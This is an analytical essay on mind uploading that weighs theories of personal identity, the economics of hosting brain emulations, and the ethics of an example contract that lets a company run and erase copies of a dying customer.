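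Closest-continuer theories handle some of these cases by identifying you with whichever later being is most closely related to you, provided that it's close enough. If your original body survives a scan, you are the person with that body. If it doesn't, you are the upload. Chalmers notes that some people find this unacceptable, because your survival could depend on something that happens entirely outside you. For example, whether an upload in Oregon is you could depend on whether someone in Ohio had kept your body alive.

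Parfit argues that you should care whether someone in the future is psychologically continuous with you, not whether that person is you. Two future people could both be psychologically continuous with you. *Cryonics, euthanasia, and the doctrine of double effect* applies this idea to uploading and argues that the resulting person's lack of an organic body doesn't by itself mean you failed to survive.

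Walker proposes a compromise based on the difference between types and tokens. The word "the" appears about twenty times on a page of a book, and each appearance is a token of the same type. *Hamlet* is also a type, and it survived the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript. Walker thinks a person is both a token, the particular body that dies in a destructive scan, and a type, the psychology that survives in every copy.

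The branching view keeps the psychological account but drops the rule against branching, so your stream of consciousness continues in every copy. The copies then have different experiences and become different people, but each was you at the moment of the split. Supporters point to patients in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Some of these patients seem to have two separate streams of consciousness afterwards, although researchers disagree about how to interpret these cases.

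The table gives each view's most natural verdict on four cases.

| View | Destructive scan, one copy | Scan, original survives | Destructive scan, two copies | Gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily | You die | Only the original is you | You die | You probably die at some unclear point |
| Psychological, no branching | You survive | Disputed | Neither copy is you | You survive |
| Closest continuer | You survive | Only the original is you | A tie, so perhaps neither is you | You survive |
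| Parfit | What matters continues | It continues in both | It continues in both | It continues |
| Walker's type and token | Your type survives, your token dies | The original is your type and token, the upload only your type | Your type survives in both, your token dies | Your type survives, and your token may not |
| Branching | You survive | You continue in both | You continue in both | You survive |

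Any view that forbids branching has trouble with the case of two copies. If you survive when one upload is made, it's strange that you would die because a second one also succeeded. Views that allow branching avoid this problem, but they have more trouble with the case where the original survives. If you wake up after the scan and the attendant says your body will now be incinerated, it's little comfort that a copy of you is doing well elsewhere.

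Walker explains this reaction by saying that you would lose your token. The type and token view also accounts fairly well for another of Walker's cases. Aliens tell you that a stroke tonight will destroy many of your memories and much of your intelligence. They can't prevent it, but they can make a healthy replica, and only one of you may live. Most people Walker has asked would rather the replica survived. To rule out concern for family, Walker stipulates that the choice is purely selfish, and argues that anyone who still picks the replica must expect to survive as the replica. On the type and token view, losing much of your type is even worse than losing your token.

 

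Such reactions are weak evidence, because they come from small, informal samples, and Walker doesn't report how people answered the purely selfish version.

A deeper problem is that people, unlike plays, may not be abstract objects. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, points out that a fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper, while the original stays where it was. Uploading a file works the same way. Goldwater argues that you can therefore upload a mind only if it is an abstract object, like the text of a novel. A novelist whose manuscript burned would be satisfied with good copies, but a painter whose canvas burned would not. Goldwater takes no position on whether minds are abstract, but argues that the leading theories of identity assume they aren't.

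Walker's view meets Goldwater's condition but raises two problems. If you should care about your type, which a molecule-for-molecule twin would share, then your own death should trouble you less if the twin lives. People also change, unlike *Hamlet*, so after a few years apart two copies might differ so much that it would be hard to call them one type.

Walker also has a practical argument. If the law treated replicas as new people, a murderer could step into a replicator and the person who stepped out would be innocent. Walker returns to punishment in *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) and argues that any theory of identity that forbids branching is deeply problematic. This is a good reason for courts to hold copies responsible, but it's less clear that a dying customer can learn from it what to expect after the scan.

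### Chalmers's arguments for and against survival

Chalmers gives one argument that you would survive uploading and one that you wouldn't. The argument against survival starts from a scan that leaves the original alive. After Dave is scanned, there are two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. It's natural to think that BioDave is Dave, and keeps Dave's house and friends, while DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave isn't Dave when the body survives, it's hard to see how destroying the body could turn DigiDave into Dave. So Dave doesn't survive a destructive scan.

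The argument for survival starts from a case of gradual replacement, in which a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month and $\text{Dave}_n$ is the result after $n$ months. If $\text{Dave}_{n+1}$ is always the same person as $\text{Dave}_n$, then $\text{Dave}_{100}$, who has no brain tissue left, is Dave. Anyone who denies this seems to have to say that in some month, replacing 1% of his brain kills him. They could say instead that Dave dies gradually, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be slowly killing us too.

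Chalmers then speeds the process up. If Dave survives uploading over 100 months, he should also survive it over hours, minutes, and then seconds. Instant destructive uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once, is the limit of this series. It's hard to see why the last small increase in speed would be fatal, so Dave survives that too.

The two conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must fail. Chalmers thinks optimists should say Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave, in something like Parfit's sense. This blocks the argument against survival, but it raises the question of which one owns Dave's house. Pessimists should say that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces the planks one by one, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new ship. This blocks the step from fast replacement to instant replacement, although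 pessimists would still have to explain why a few seconds of overlap between old and new parts matters so much.

Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading, but would hesitate before going through with it. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival, and confident that it's the safest kind of uploading. But it's also the kind that researchers are furthest from performing.

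Other philosophers are divided too. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, which asked about teletransportation instead of uploading. In it, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31% that the traveller dies. Those who favoured a psychological view of identity split 67% to 22% for survival, while those who favoured a biological view split 70% to 12% against. Uploading should look worse than teletransportation to many of them, because the teletransported traveller still has a human brain.

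### Who the customer would be after the scan

The example contract gives the customer one hosted instance (clause 2) and lets the company run 100 others as workers and then erase them (clause 3). If uploads aren't conscious, the customer is dead and gets nothing from the hosted instance, and running and erasing the workers harms no one.

If uploads are conscious and the bodily view is right, the customer still dies, but up to 101 new people now exist. One of them gets 20 years of hosting that the customer arranged. The other 100 must do work that the customer agreed to, and whether one person can give that consent for another is a serious question.

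On a psychological view with a rule against branching, the customer survives if the company starts only the hosted instance. Starting workers under clause 3 could end the customer's survival, even if the hosted instance noticed nothing. A closest-continuer theorist has to decide what "closest" means. After five years, the hosted instance has an unbroken history since it first woke up, but a worker newly started from the scan file is more like the person who signed.

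On Parfit's view and the branching view, the customer has as much reason to care about each of the 100 workers as about the hosted instance, at least at the moment of the scan. Someone who expects to wake up comfortably in retirement is considering only one of the 101 instances, and the workers account for 100 of the 120 years of running time. These views make the contract more attractive than it first appears if a year of work followed by erasure is worth living, and much worse if it isn't.

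On Walker's view, the customer's token dies in the scan and their type survives in every instance. The type also survives when the company erases the workers, as long as the hosted instance keeps running. But each worker is a token with a year of its own experience, and Walker thinks losing a token is a real loss. Walker would rather lose a new copy of *Hamlet* than one kept since college, which suggests the loss grows with the length of the contract.

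A customer therefore needs a view of personal identity to choose sensible terms. Someone who accepts branching should negotiate hard over clause 3, because they may be negotiating for themselves, while someone who holds the bodily view has no selfish reason to sign.

### Agar's wager and Levy's reply

Nobody is likely to settle these questions before someone has to choose whether to upload, so Agar asks what that person should do. Agar's argument, called Searle's Wager, takes its form from Pascal's wager, which holds that you should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If you refuse to upload, you go on living whether or not computers can think. If you upload and they can, you get a longer life and a faster mind. If you upload and they can't, you are dead, and a machine without experiences has taken your place. Agar argues that even someone who is 80% confident that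 computers can think should refuse, because a 20% chance of death is too high.

Whether that follows depends on what is at stake. Let $p$ be the probability that you survive as a conscious upload, $U$ the value of that life, and $L$ the value of the life you would have otherwise. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet only when

$$pU > L.$$

At $p = 0.8$, the upload's life has to be worth more than 1.25 times the ordinary one. If you also think there is only a 50% chance that a conscious upload would be you, $p$ falls to 0.4, and the upload's life has to be worth more than 2.5 times as much.

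Agar argues that it wouldn't be worth that much more. Agar expects that by the time uploading is possible, medicine will offer very long and healthy lives to people who keep their brains, so $L$ will be large. The extra benefits of uploading may also add less than they seem to, just as most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. Agar also worries that a vastly more intelligent version of you might stop caring about your children.

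In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) objects to Agar's claim that any probability of death above zero makes uploading irrational, because too many actions might lead to death for this to be a usable rule. In IEET's account of the debate, Levy's examples include crossing the road and the brain implants that Agar seems to accept, which carry some small risk of ending consciousness. Levy also thinks uploading is less likely to mean death than Agar allows, but remains agnostic about whether it would be rational.

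The objection succeeds against the strong version of the wager, but Agar gave that version up. According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), Agar conceded that the risk has to pass some reasonable threshold, then argued that it does, because some informed people doubt that machines can be conscious and we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. Agar compares uploading to betting your life on a philosophical theory such as physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Agar is fairly sure physicalism is true but wouldn't take that bet. The blog post's complaint that this example restates the wager without adding support for it seems right.

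Agar makes an exception for people with terminal illnesses. They have little to lose, so $L$ is close to zero and even a small $p$ seems to be enough. That would make the wager irrelevant to the customer in the example contract, who is dying. But the wager doesn't account for the possibility that the customer regrets waking up.

### What a bad outcome does to the calculation

Consider an invented case that includes this possibility. The values measure how good or bad the outcome is for the customer, with zero for no further experience:

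| Outcome | Probability | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer survives and has a good life | 20% | +50 | +10 |
| The customer survives and someone misuses the upload | 5% | −300 | −15 |
| Nothing, because the scan fails, the upload isn't conscious, or it is someone else | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | −5 |

Misuse gets a large negative value because an upload can't count on death to end its suffering. Someone who stole the file, for example, could run it for a very long time.

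A customer who would otherwise die the same day should still refuse, because the scan's total is −5 and death's is zero. They have no remaining life to lose, but the scan could leave them worse off than death. The margin is small, though. If the probability of misuse fell below about 3.3% and the probability of "nothing" rose by the same amount, the total would be positive and they should accept. If they had to give up some last good months worth +2 to be scanned in time, misuse would have to fall below about 2.7% before they should accept.

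A healthy person who uploads gives up the rest of their life. If that is worth +40, uploading leaves them 45 points worse off. Even if there were no risk of misuse, uploading would be worth only +10, and they would need more than an 80% chance of a good life to accept. With a 5% risk of misuse, no chance of a good life would be high enough for them to accept.

Doubt about whether the upload would be the same person doesn't make the deal worthwhile for the dying customer. The more likely the upload is to be someone else, the less likely the customer is to enjoy the good life or suffer the misuse. Halving both probabilities changes the total from −5 to −2.5, which is still negative. *Practitioner forecasts* similarly suggests that who controls an upload's computer may worry people more if they think the upload would be them. People who think it would be someone else have less to fear for themselves,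 but they would still be exposing another person to the misuse.

Signing could also become the better choice if the dying customer could limit the harm from misuse. If a reliable way to shut the upload down reduced the loss from 300 to 100, the total would be $10 - 5 = +5$, and signing would be better even if the odds of survival stayed the same.

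## What running a human mind would cost and what its work would be worth

Under the example contract, the company must run the customer's upload for 20 years (clause 2), and it can earn the money back by putting 100 copies to work for a year each (clause 3). Whether any company would offer these terms depends on how much it costs to run an upload for a year and how much someone would pay for a year of its work. Both numbers are very uncertain, but published figures for brain models allow a rough estimate.

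### Memory and processing power for one upload

A running upload has to keep the current state of every neuron and synapse in fast memory, because the program constantly reads and changes it. Zanichelli and colleagues give a memory requirement of 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron for a mouse. If human neurons need the same, the 86 billion in a human brain would take up 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a processor for AI data centres, has 288 gigabytes of memory, so one upload would fill about 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors.

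The same estimate gives 300,000 to 4 million calculations per second for each neuron, or 0.03 to 0.34 exaFLOP/s for a human brain (an exaFLOP/s is a billion billion calculations per second). Zanichelli and colleagues assume that one such processor can reach 0.1 petaFLOP/s, which is a ten-thousandth of an exaFLOP/s. At that rate 4,500 processors could do 0.45 exaFLOP/s, which is enough, so the host would be paying mainly for memory.

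However, the website that Zanichelli and colleagues published alongside the report gives about 10 exaFLOP/s for a human, roughly 30 to 400 times as much as the report does. The two versions also give different figures for the mouse, but similar ones for memory.

The likely explanation is that the lower figure mostly covers the neurons and the higher one covers the synapses too. A detailed model of one neuron takes from a few hundred to over a thousand calculations per millisecond, and splitting the neuron into five compartments multiplies this by about five. That already accounts for 0.3 to 4 million per second, with little left over for synapses. But a simple program updates every synapse about 10,000 times a second, whether or not a signal has arrived. With $10^{14}$ synapses and perhaps ten calculations per update, this requires

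$$10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 10 = 10^{19} \text{ calculations per second},$$

or 10 exaFLOP/s.

An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude, which would bring the total to around the lower figure. Few programs for graphics processors work this way yet, and the savings shrink when many neurons fire at once. A straightforward program would therefore need the higher figure now, though a very well-written one might need only roughly the lower.

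### The yearly bill

Cloud companies rent out an older processor, Nvidia's H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, for about $2 an hour. If a 288-gigabyte processor rents for $5 an hour, a year's rental costs about $44,000. The table applies this assumed price to several estimates. For example, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) estimates that a human-sized model with the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 processors.

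| Basis of the estimate | Processors | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte per neuron | 300 | $13 million |
| 15 kilobytes per neuron | 4,500 | $200 million |
| 30 kilobytes per neuron | 9,000 | $390 million |
| Schons's estimate | 20,000 | $880 million |
| 100 kilobytes per neuron | 30,000 | $1.3 billion |
| 10 exaFLOP/s at 0.1 petaFLOP/s per processor | 100,000 | $4.4 billion |

The 1-kilobyte and 100-kilobyte rows use the ends of the range that Schons gives for digital neurons. One kilobyte is almost certainly too little for a human neuron. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, and an average human neuron has over a thousand synapses, so a list of its connections would take up more than 5 kilobytes without clever compression. Simpler neuron models save less memory than one might expect, because the synapses use most of it. Deleting the weakest synapses would save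 more, but nobody knows what that would do to the person.

Owning the machine could be much cheaper than renting it. El Capitan, a US government supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for two to four uploads. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a supercomputer at $600 million. If a machine with El Capitan's memory cost that much and lasted five years, each upload would cost $30 million to $60 million a year before electricity and staff.

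Memory is also getting cheaper, though more slowly than processing. El Capitan has about 540 times the memory of a leading machine from 2004, and about 42,400 times the processing power. A 540-fold increase over 20 years is a doubling every 2.2 years. If the price of fast memory halved at the same rate, a $200 million bill would fall to $200,000 in about 22 years. This is a crude extrapolation, because the memory in the largest machines also depends on how much governments spend.

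Another option is to run the upload slowly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains the economist Robin Hanson's reasoning that an upload running twice as fast as another needs about twice as much processing power but about the same amount of memory. Running an upload at a tenth of normal speed would therefore save little if memory makes up most of the cost.

A host could get around this by running the upload at full speed for one hour in ten and storing it on cheap disks the rest of the time. If each processor can read 5 gigabytes a second from disk, reloading takes about a minute. The processors could run nine other customers in between, which cuts the cost by nearly 90%. The upload would notice the pauses only because nine hours would have passed in the outside world each time. The example contract would allow this if "20 years" means 20 calendar years, but the customer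 would then experience only two of them.

### What the bill leaves out

The biggest omission is the links between processors. An upload spread over thousands of processors has to pass signals between them constantly, and the processors sit idle while they wait. According to Schons, this is the main reason Lu and others' human-sized model ran at 1/120 of normal speed on 14,012 processors. Even at $2 an hour per processor, one year of experience at that speed would take 120 years and cost about $29 billion. The model also averaged only 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain.

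Faster processors alone won't solve the problem of moving data between them. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the capacity of the links between processors has grown by a factor of only 1.4 over the same interval. Event-driven programs would help because they send less data.

The links also limit how much a host could speed up an upload. A program that simulates a brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds has to finish each step in 0.1 microseconds to run 1,000 times faster than the brain. Light travels 30 metres in that time, and a hall with thousands of processors could easily be longer. Much faster uploads might still be possible on compact, purpose-built hardware, because signals in circuit boards travel at least a million times faster than signals in nerve fibres. *Scales*, a chapter of Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016),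 gives speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres per second for nerve fibres and about half the speed of light for circuit boards.

The models behind the cost estimate also leave out neuromodulators, glia and long-term learning. Any worker would need long-term learning, and adding it means storing more values for each synapse, which could easily double the memory. The whole estimate also depends on how much biological detail an upload needs. Sandberg and Bostrom's range for a human brain runs from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ calculations per second, and no foreseeable computer could reach the top of that range.

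Scanning a brain would also be expensive. Schons guesses that the first human brain emulation will cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years. It would probably combine data from many people, so it wouldn't be an upload of anyone in particular. Extrapolating from mouse projects, Schons estimates that each human wiring map after the first would still cost tens of billions at current equipment prices.

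### Hanson's argument that wages would fall

The best-known argument about the economics of uploads is that copying would make labour so abundant that wages would collapse. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start with no savings and need to find its own clients. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she agrees if the copy's life would be worth living. If the copy can't afford its hardware, it can borrow the money and repay it from its wages.

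Suppose a year of legal work earns $w$, a year of hardware costs $h$ (including the interest on the loan), and the upload needs at least $m$ to live on. She agrees to more copies as long as

$$w > h + m.$$

Each copy is another lawyer looking for work, so the wage $w$ falls to $h + m$. This happens even if only a few uploads are willing to keep copying themselves, provided there are too many of them to agree to keep wages up. If hardware costs $20,000 a year and one lawyer wants $50,000 to live on, she stops copying herself when the wage falls to $70,000. If another will accept $5,000, copying continues until the wage is $25,000. Most lawyers are then copies of the second one, and a human who needs $100,000 a year has to find other work.

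Over time, the uploads who accept the lowest living standards become the most numerous. Investors speed this up because such people are the most likely to repay their loans. So $m$ falls too, and wages approach the cost of hardware plus whatever an upload needs to stay productive.

Hanson thinks total wealth should grow, so people who own shares or land could stop working and still get richer. People who have only their wages would lose, and he suggests taxing uploads to compensate them.

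The logic seems sound if its premises hold, but several of them are doubtful, including the premise that hardware is cheap. Nobody would lend a lawyer the money for a copy that costs $200 million a year to run. Even under Hanson's more modest assumption of $10^{15}$ bits of memory per mind, a copy would need about 430 of the 288-gigabyte processors, which would cost $19 million a year at the assumed rent.

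The argument also depends on competition. A company with the only good scan of an excellent lawyer could limit the number of copies and keep its prices high, as software companies do. Hanson expects some families of copies to control their numbers this way. Copies of one person may also think too much alike to be useful in creative work, and a labour market takes time to absorb new workers. Governments could forbid copying, though Hanson expects some country would eventually allow it.

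Bryan Caplan, an economist who debated Hanson in 2016, disagrees with him about who would set $m$. He expects owners to control most uploads and treat them effectively as slaves, so the price of labour would still fall, but the uploads would have no say in it. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that humans could supervise such workers. If uploads ran 1,000 times faster than people, a manager who checked on them once a day would leave them unsupervised for almost three years of their time. Firms that let their uploads make decisions might then outcompete firms that didn't.

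### Whether anyone would want the work

The most important premise of Hanson's "If Uploads Come First" is that uploads will arrive before human-level AI. He wrote that if AI turned out to be as hard as understanding the brain, human workers would stay valuable and copying them would be profitable. The premise was reasonable in 1994, but it looks very weak now, because AI agents in 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

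They are also far cheaper than an upload would be. If an agent produces 5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in a day of programming, at $30 per million tokens, the day's work costs $150. Running an upload for eight hours on 4,500 to 9,000 processors, at $5 an hour each, would cost $180,000 to $360,000. A human programmer who charges $100 an hour costs $800 for the same eight hours.

Cheaper hardware wouldn't close the gap between uploads and AI, because both run on the same hardware. If one copy of a leading AI model needs 16 processors, a host could replace a single upload with 280 to 560 copies of the AI, each able to serve many customers at once. An upload needs far more computing power because it has to reproduce how a brain does a task, and most of a brain's activity has nothing to do with writing software. In a report on brain computation from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving,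 Joe Carlsmith notes that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. He estimated that about $10^{15}$ calculations per second would probably be enough to match what a brain can do, given the right software, which is at least 26 times less than the lowest figure for an upload.

A company could try to make uploads cheaper by training an ordinary AI model to copy what one of them does. This might work well for short tasks. But the model would be a simulation of the upload's work, and once it was good enough, the company would have no reason to run the other 99 workers.

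Uploads could still matter economically if they arrived before AI could do most jobs, but this seems unlikely. Schons's guess for the first human emulation is the late 2040s, and the median neuroscientist in the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues said 2125. AI might bring these dates forward a lot by tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing better simulation software. It would have more trouble speeding up physical steps such as preparing tissue, building thousands of microscopes, and testing the whole process on mice before risking a person. And an AI good enough at research to deliver uploading decades early could presumably also do the work that uploads were meant to sell.

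The order could change if governments halted AI development for a long time but let brain research continue. Some customers might also insist on a human mind, or the law might require one for certain decisions. But most of these customers could hire a biological human for much less.

Mark Bahner, another of Caplan's commenters, argues that a complete copy of a person would have human faults such as laziness and prejudice, and that many people would want it to have legal rights, including a minimum wage. He therefore expects companies to build self-driving cars rather than emulate a talented driver.

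### What else a host could gain

A host might not need an upload's labour if customers could pay for hosting. At a constant $200 million a year, 20 years of hosting costs $4 billion. If the price halves every 2.2 years, the total falls to about $650 million, most of it spent in the first few years. Nectome's rule for storage is to set aside 100 times the yearly cost, which for hosting would mean a $20 billion endowment at the start. Only a few very rich people could afford hosting at these prices.

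Research data is a more plausible source of income, at least for the first few uploads. Scientists could watch every neuron in a working human mind, which no method allows in a living person, and repeat an experiment from the same starting point. Schons suggests trying some experiments on emulations before doing them in living tissue, for example in mental health research. But the existing market is small. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. All of an average year's spending, $800 million, would rent two to four uploads. Drug companies could pay more, but they would probably learn much less from the hundredth upload than from the first.

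A host might also want a particular person's judgement. A family firm might want its late founder's advice, or an AI developer might want a working example of human values to learn from. Schons became interested in brain emulation partly because it might help align AI with human values, but has since become less sure of this because AI is developing so fast.

This is the one thing a generic AI can't supply, and it's hard to price. But running an upload costs at least $22,500 an hour at the assumed rent, so even one that earned $10,000 an hour as a consultant wouldn't cover its costs. A living person can also answer questions about their values without a brain scan. The case for uploading is stronger for someone who has died, provided the copy is accurate. If the model gets the rules of learning slightly wrong, the founder's judgement might drift over the years, as if the founder were on an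 unfamiliar drug.

### The balance of the example contract

Let $v$ be what a worker earns for the company in a year, $h$ the cost of running one instance for a year, and $S$ the cost of the scan. If the company uses all its rights under clause 3, its balance is

$$100(v - h) - 20h - S = 100v - 120h - S.$$

Even if the scan were free, each worker would have to earn at least 1.2 times its running cost, because every five workers also support one year of the customer's retirement. If $v$ is below $h$, the company loses less by running no workers, but it still loses $20h + S$.

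The table leaves out the cost of the scan and uses a high and a low value for an upload's labour. The high value is $1 million a year, for 5,000 hours of work at $200 an hour. The low value is $10,000 a year, or $2 an hour, for a world in which AI does similar work for almost nothing.

| Cost of running one instance for a year | Balance if labour is worth $1 million | Balance if labour is worth $10,000 |
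|---|---|---|
| $200 million | −$4 billion | −$4 billion |
| $1 million | −$20 million | −$20 million |
| $100,000 | +$88 million | −$2 million |
| $1,000 | +$99.9 million | +$880,000 |

At today's prices, the company would never start the workers, whether their labour was valuable or cheap. If prices halved every 2.2 years, hosting would take around 17 years to fall to about $830,000 a year, where the company would break even on valuable labour. For it to break even on cheap labour, hosting would have to fall to about $8,300 a year, which would take around 32 years. By then, the cheaper hardware would probably have lowered the value of the labour further.

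The cost of the scan could easily eliminate the profit. In the table's $88 million case, the company makes money only if the scan costs less than that, and Schons's extrapolated cost is hundreds of times higher. Training also reduces the profit. If each worker starts from the original scan file and takes three months to learn the job, the company loses a quarter of the year's work, and the training is lost when the company erases the worker.

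A company would also lose money on the contract in the world Hanson describes. Once many companies can copy good workers, competition drives $v$ down towards $h$, and clause 3 no longer earns enough to pay for clause 2. So the terms make sense for a company only in a fairly narrow period, when scanning and hosting have become cheap but skilled uploads are still scarce and AI can't replace them.

A company that had already signed could limit its losses by waiting, because clause 2 guarantees 20 years but sets no start date. If the price of hosting kept halving every 2.2 years, leaving the customer's file on a disk for 11 years would cut the bill from about $650 million to $20 million. The customer wouldn't experience the delay, but the company might go bankrupt during it.

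## Whether a person can consent for future copies

Suppose hosting becomes cheap enough that a company offers the example contract and a dying customer signs it. Consent can make it permissible to do things to a person that would otherwise wrong them, such as surgery. The customer's signature has to cover a scan that kills them (clause 1) and, for each of 100 instances that don't exist yet, a year's work followed by erasure (clause 3). The customer is deciding about their own brain when they agree to the scan, but they may be deciding for other people when they agree to the work and erasure.

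Consent is generally valid only if the person has the relevant information, has the mental capacity to decide, isn't under improper pressure, and can change their mind.

### Consent to the scan

Informed consent is hardest to get for Clause 1. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg compares making a human emulation to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of "success". The first customer couldn't ask anyone what it was like to wake up as an upload. Later customers could ask, but an accurate copy would say it had survived whether or not the original person had.

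The philosopher L.A. Paul raises a further difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach you things you couldn't have learned any other way, and also change what you want. Paul argues that you can't choose them rationally by imagining how much you would like them. Waking up as software would presumably be such an experience.

A person can give valid consent without knowing what the outcome will feel like. Louis Washkansky, who received the first human heart transplant in 1967, had no earlier patient to ask. A person can agree to a gamble with unknown odds if they know that the odds are unknown. The customer also needs to know that, unlike with a transplant, nobody may ever be able to tell whether uploading worked in the sense they care about.

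The company would have to disclose everything it knows, including how its animal emulations turned out, how detailed its neuron model is, and how fast the upload will run. It should also ask what the customer wants done if the scan partly fails. Sandberg warns that early scans could produce brain-damaged emulations, which people would have a duty to look after and perhaps no right to switch off. Clause 1 covers none of this, but the company could add it fairly easily.

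Capacity to consent is a more familiar problem. A dying person may be confused, sedated or depressed, and doctors already deal with this by assessing patients and asking them again later. The hard case is a customer with dementia who signs while competent and later resists the scan. The safest rule is that the company can't then scan them.

A fatal illness isn't improper pressure in itself. Patients who agree to dangerous surgery because they would otherwise die still give valid consent. The worry is what the company could demand in return for a scan. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, starts by defining you as vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, you can get it only from them, and they can withhold it as they please. If only one company offers scans, the customer is roughly in this position and might accept clause 3 only because it comes with clause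 1. A competing company would reduce the pressure.

The customer can withdraw until the anaesthetic takes effect. Kidney donors can't change their minds after the operation either, and their consent is valid. So clause 1 could meet all four conditions, about as well as consent to a very risky first operation does. The other clauses are harder to justify because they govern someone who can talk and may want to stop.

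### The argument that the workers have already agreed

The company could defend clause 3 like this:

1. The customer agreed that the company could put 100 instances to work for a year each and then erase them.
2. Each of these instances remembers agreeing.
3. Anyone who remembers agreeing to something is bound by it.
4. So each instance is bound to do the work and accept the erasure.

The first premise is true in the sense that the customer signed. But many customers would picture themselves as the instance that gets 20 years of hosting, so they would be agreeing to a burden they expected somebody else to carry. The contract encourages this, because any right the customer gives up on the workers' behalf is worth money to the company, which can offer a longer or more comfortable retirement in exchange.

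Whether the second premise holds depends on when the customer signed and what the company did afterwards. A brain takes time to turn a new experience into a lasting memory, so if the customer signed an hour before the scan, the instances might not remember signing. Clause 4 also lets the company change the software, so the company could insert a memory of agreeing or delete the customer's doubts.

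The third premise is false as it stands. You still owe the rent if you forget signing a lease, and you wouldn't owe your neighbour's rent if someone gave you their memory of signing one. You are bound because you made the agreement, so the argument works only if each worker is the person who signed. Theories of identity disagree about whether that is true.

If a worker is a new person, the customer had no authority to sign for them. Parents make many decisions for their children, but they can't commit an unborn child to a year of labour followed by death. Chomanski points out that an emulation can't accept or refuse its own creation, whereas airline passengers choose to trust a pilot with their lives. The company might reply that the worker would never have existed without the contract, and that a year worth living is better than nothing. Even if that's true, it doesn't entitle the company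 to the work. Parents don't own their children's labour, even though most children wouldn't exist if their parents had made different plans.

The argument is stronger if each worker is the customer, as the branching view implies. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) notes that people are already held responsible for what they did at an earlier time, and suggests that closely related instances could share rights and responsibilities in a similar way. But if all 101 instances made the agreement, they all have a claim to what the company gave in return. Dividing the 20 years of hosting equally would give each instance about ten weeks, but the contract gives all of it to one.

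The workers also have no realistic way to withdraw. A worker under clause 3 exists only on the company's machines, so they can't leave as an employee could. The company could respond to a resignation by erasing the worker and starting another copy who hasn't resigned.

Erasure needs separate consent. In Oregon, a patient who wants medical help to die has to repeat the request and then take the drugs themselves. Under clause 3, the customer makes the only request, before the worker wakes up.

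The best reply is that erasing a copy is less bad than killing someone who has no copies. Sandberg suggests that emulations could have "partial deaths", in which they are restored from a backup and lose only the memories formed since it was made. Losing an hour this way seems no worse than forgetting an hour because of a sedative. But a worker would lose a whole year, and even Moravec thinks that killing a copy after a year apart is murder.

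### Selling yourself into slavery

Philosophers have long argued about whether a free person may sell themselves into slavery. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society should refuse to enforce such a contract. He reasoned that we respect people's choices to protect their freedom, and someone who sells themselves gives up all their later choices in a single act. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought that a free system would allow the sale.

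Clause 3 lasts only a year, so for the hosted instance it is roughly like an apprenticeship or a term in the army. But that year is all the time a worker has after waking up, so Mill's objection applies fully to the workers.

Nozick added that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another. He could therefore allow clause 3 only if each worker is the same person as the customer. If the workers are new people, the clause is unacceptable on his view as well as Mill's.

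Hanson takes a more economic approach in *The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, where he disputes the claim, which he attributes to Caplan, that all uploads would be fully enslaved. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights that an owner can hold in different combinations. Under "full control", the owner decides nearly everything and uses pain to force people to work. Under "mixed control", workers decide many of the details and can keep some income. Free people sell mixed control over themselves for short periods in ordinary jobs, which differ from slavery mainly in how easily workers can change jobs. Under "debt", people have to repay a loan but mostly choose their own work and where to live.

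Hanson thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and doesn't strongly object to the other packages when people choose them freely. He also notes that people in hard times sometimes sold themselves or their children because it was better than starving. The dying customer is in a similar position.

Clauses 3 and 4 together go further than full control, since no slave owner could edit a slave's wish to leave. Hanson expects debt to be enough for most jobs, because complex work needs motivated workers and slavery hurts motivation, but that argument is weaker if the company can change what its workers want.

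Under a debt contract, the workers would probably have to do much less work. Suppose hosting costs $100,000 a year and a worker earns $1 million. Hosting the customer for 20 years would cost $2 million, or $20,000 for each of the 100 workers, who could repay it from their surplus in about eight days. If the scan cost $50 million, each would owe another $500,000, and repayment would take about seven months. The company profits from the rest of the year's work that clause 3 requires.

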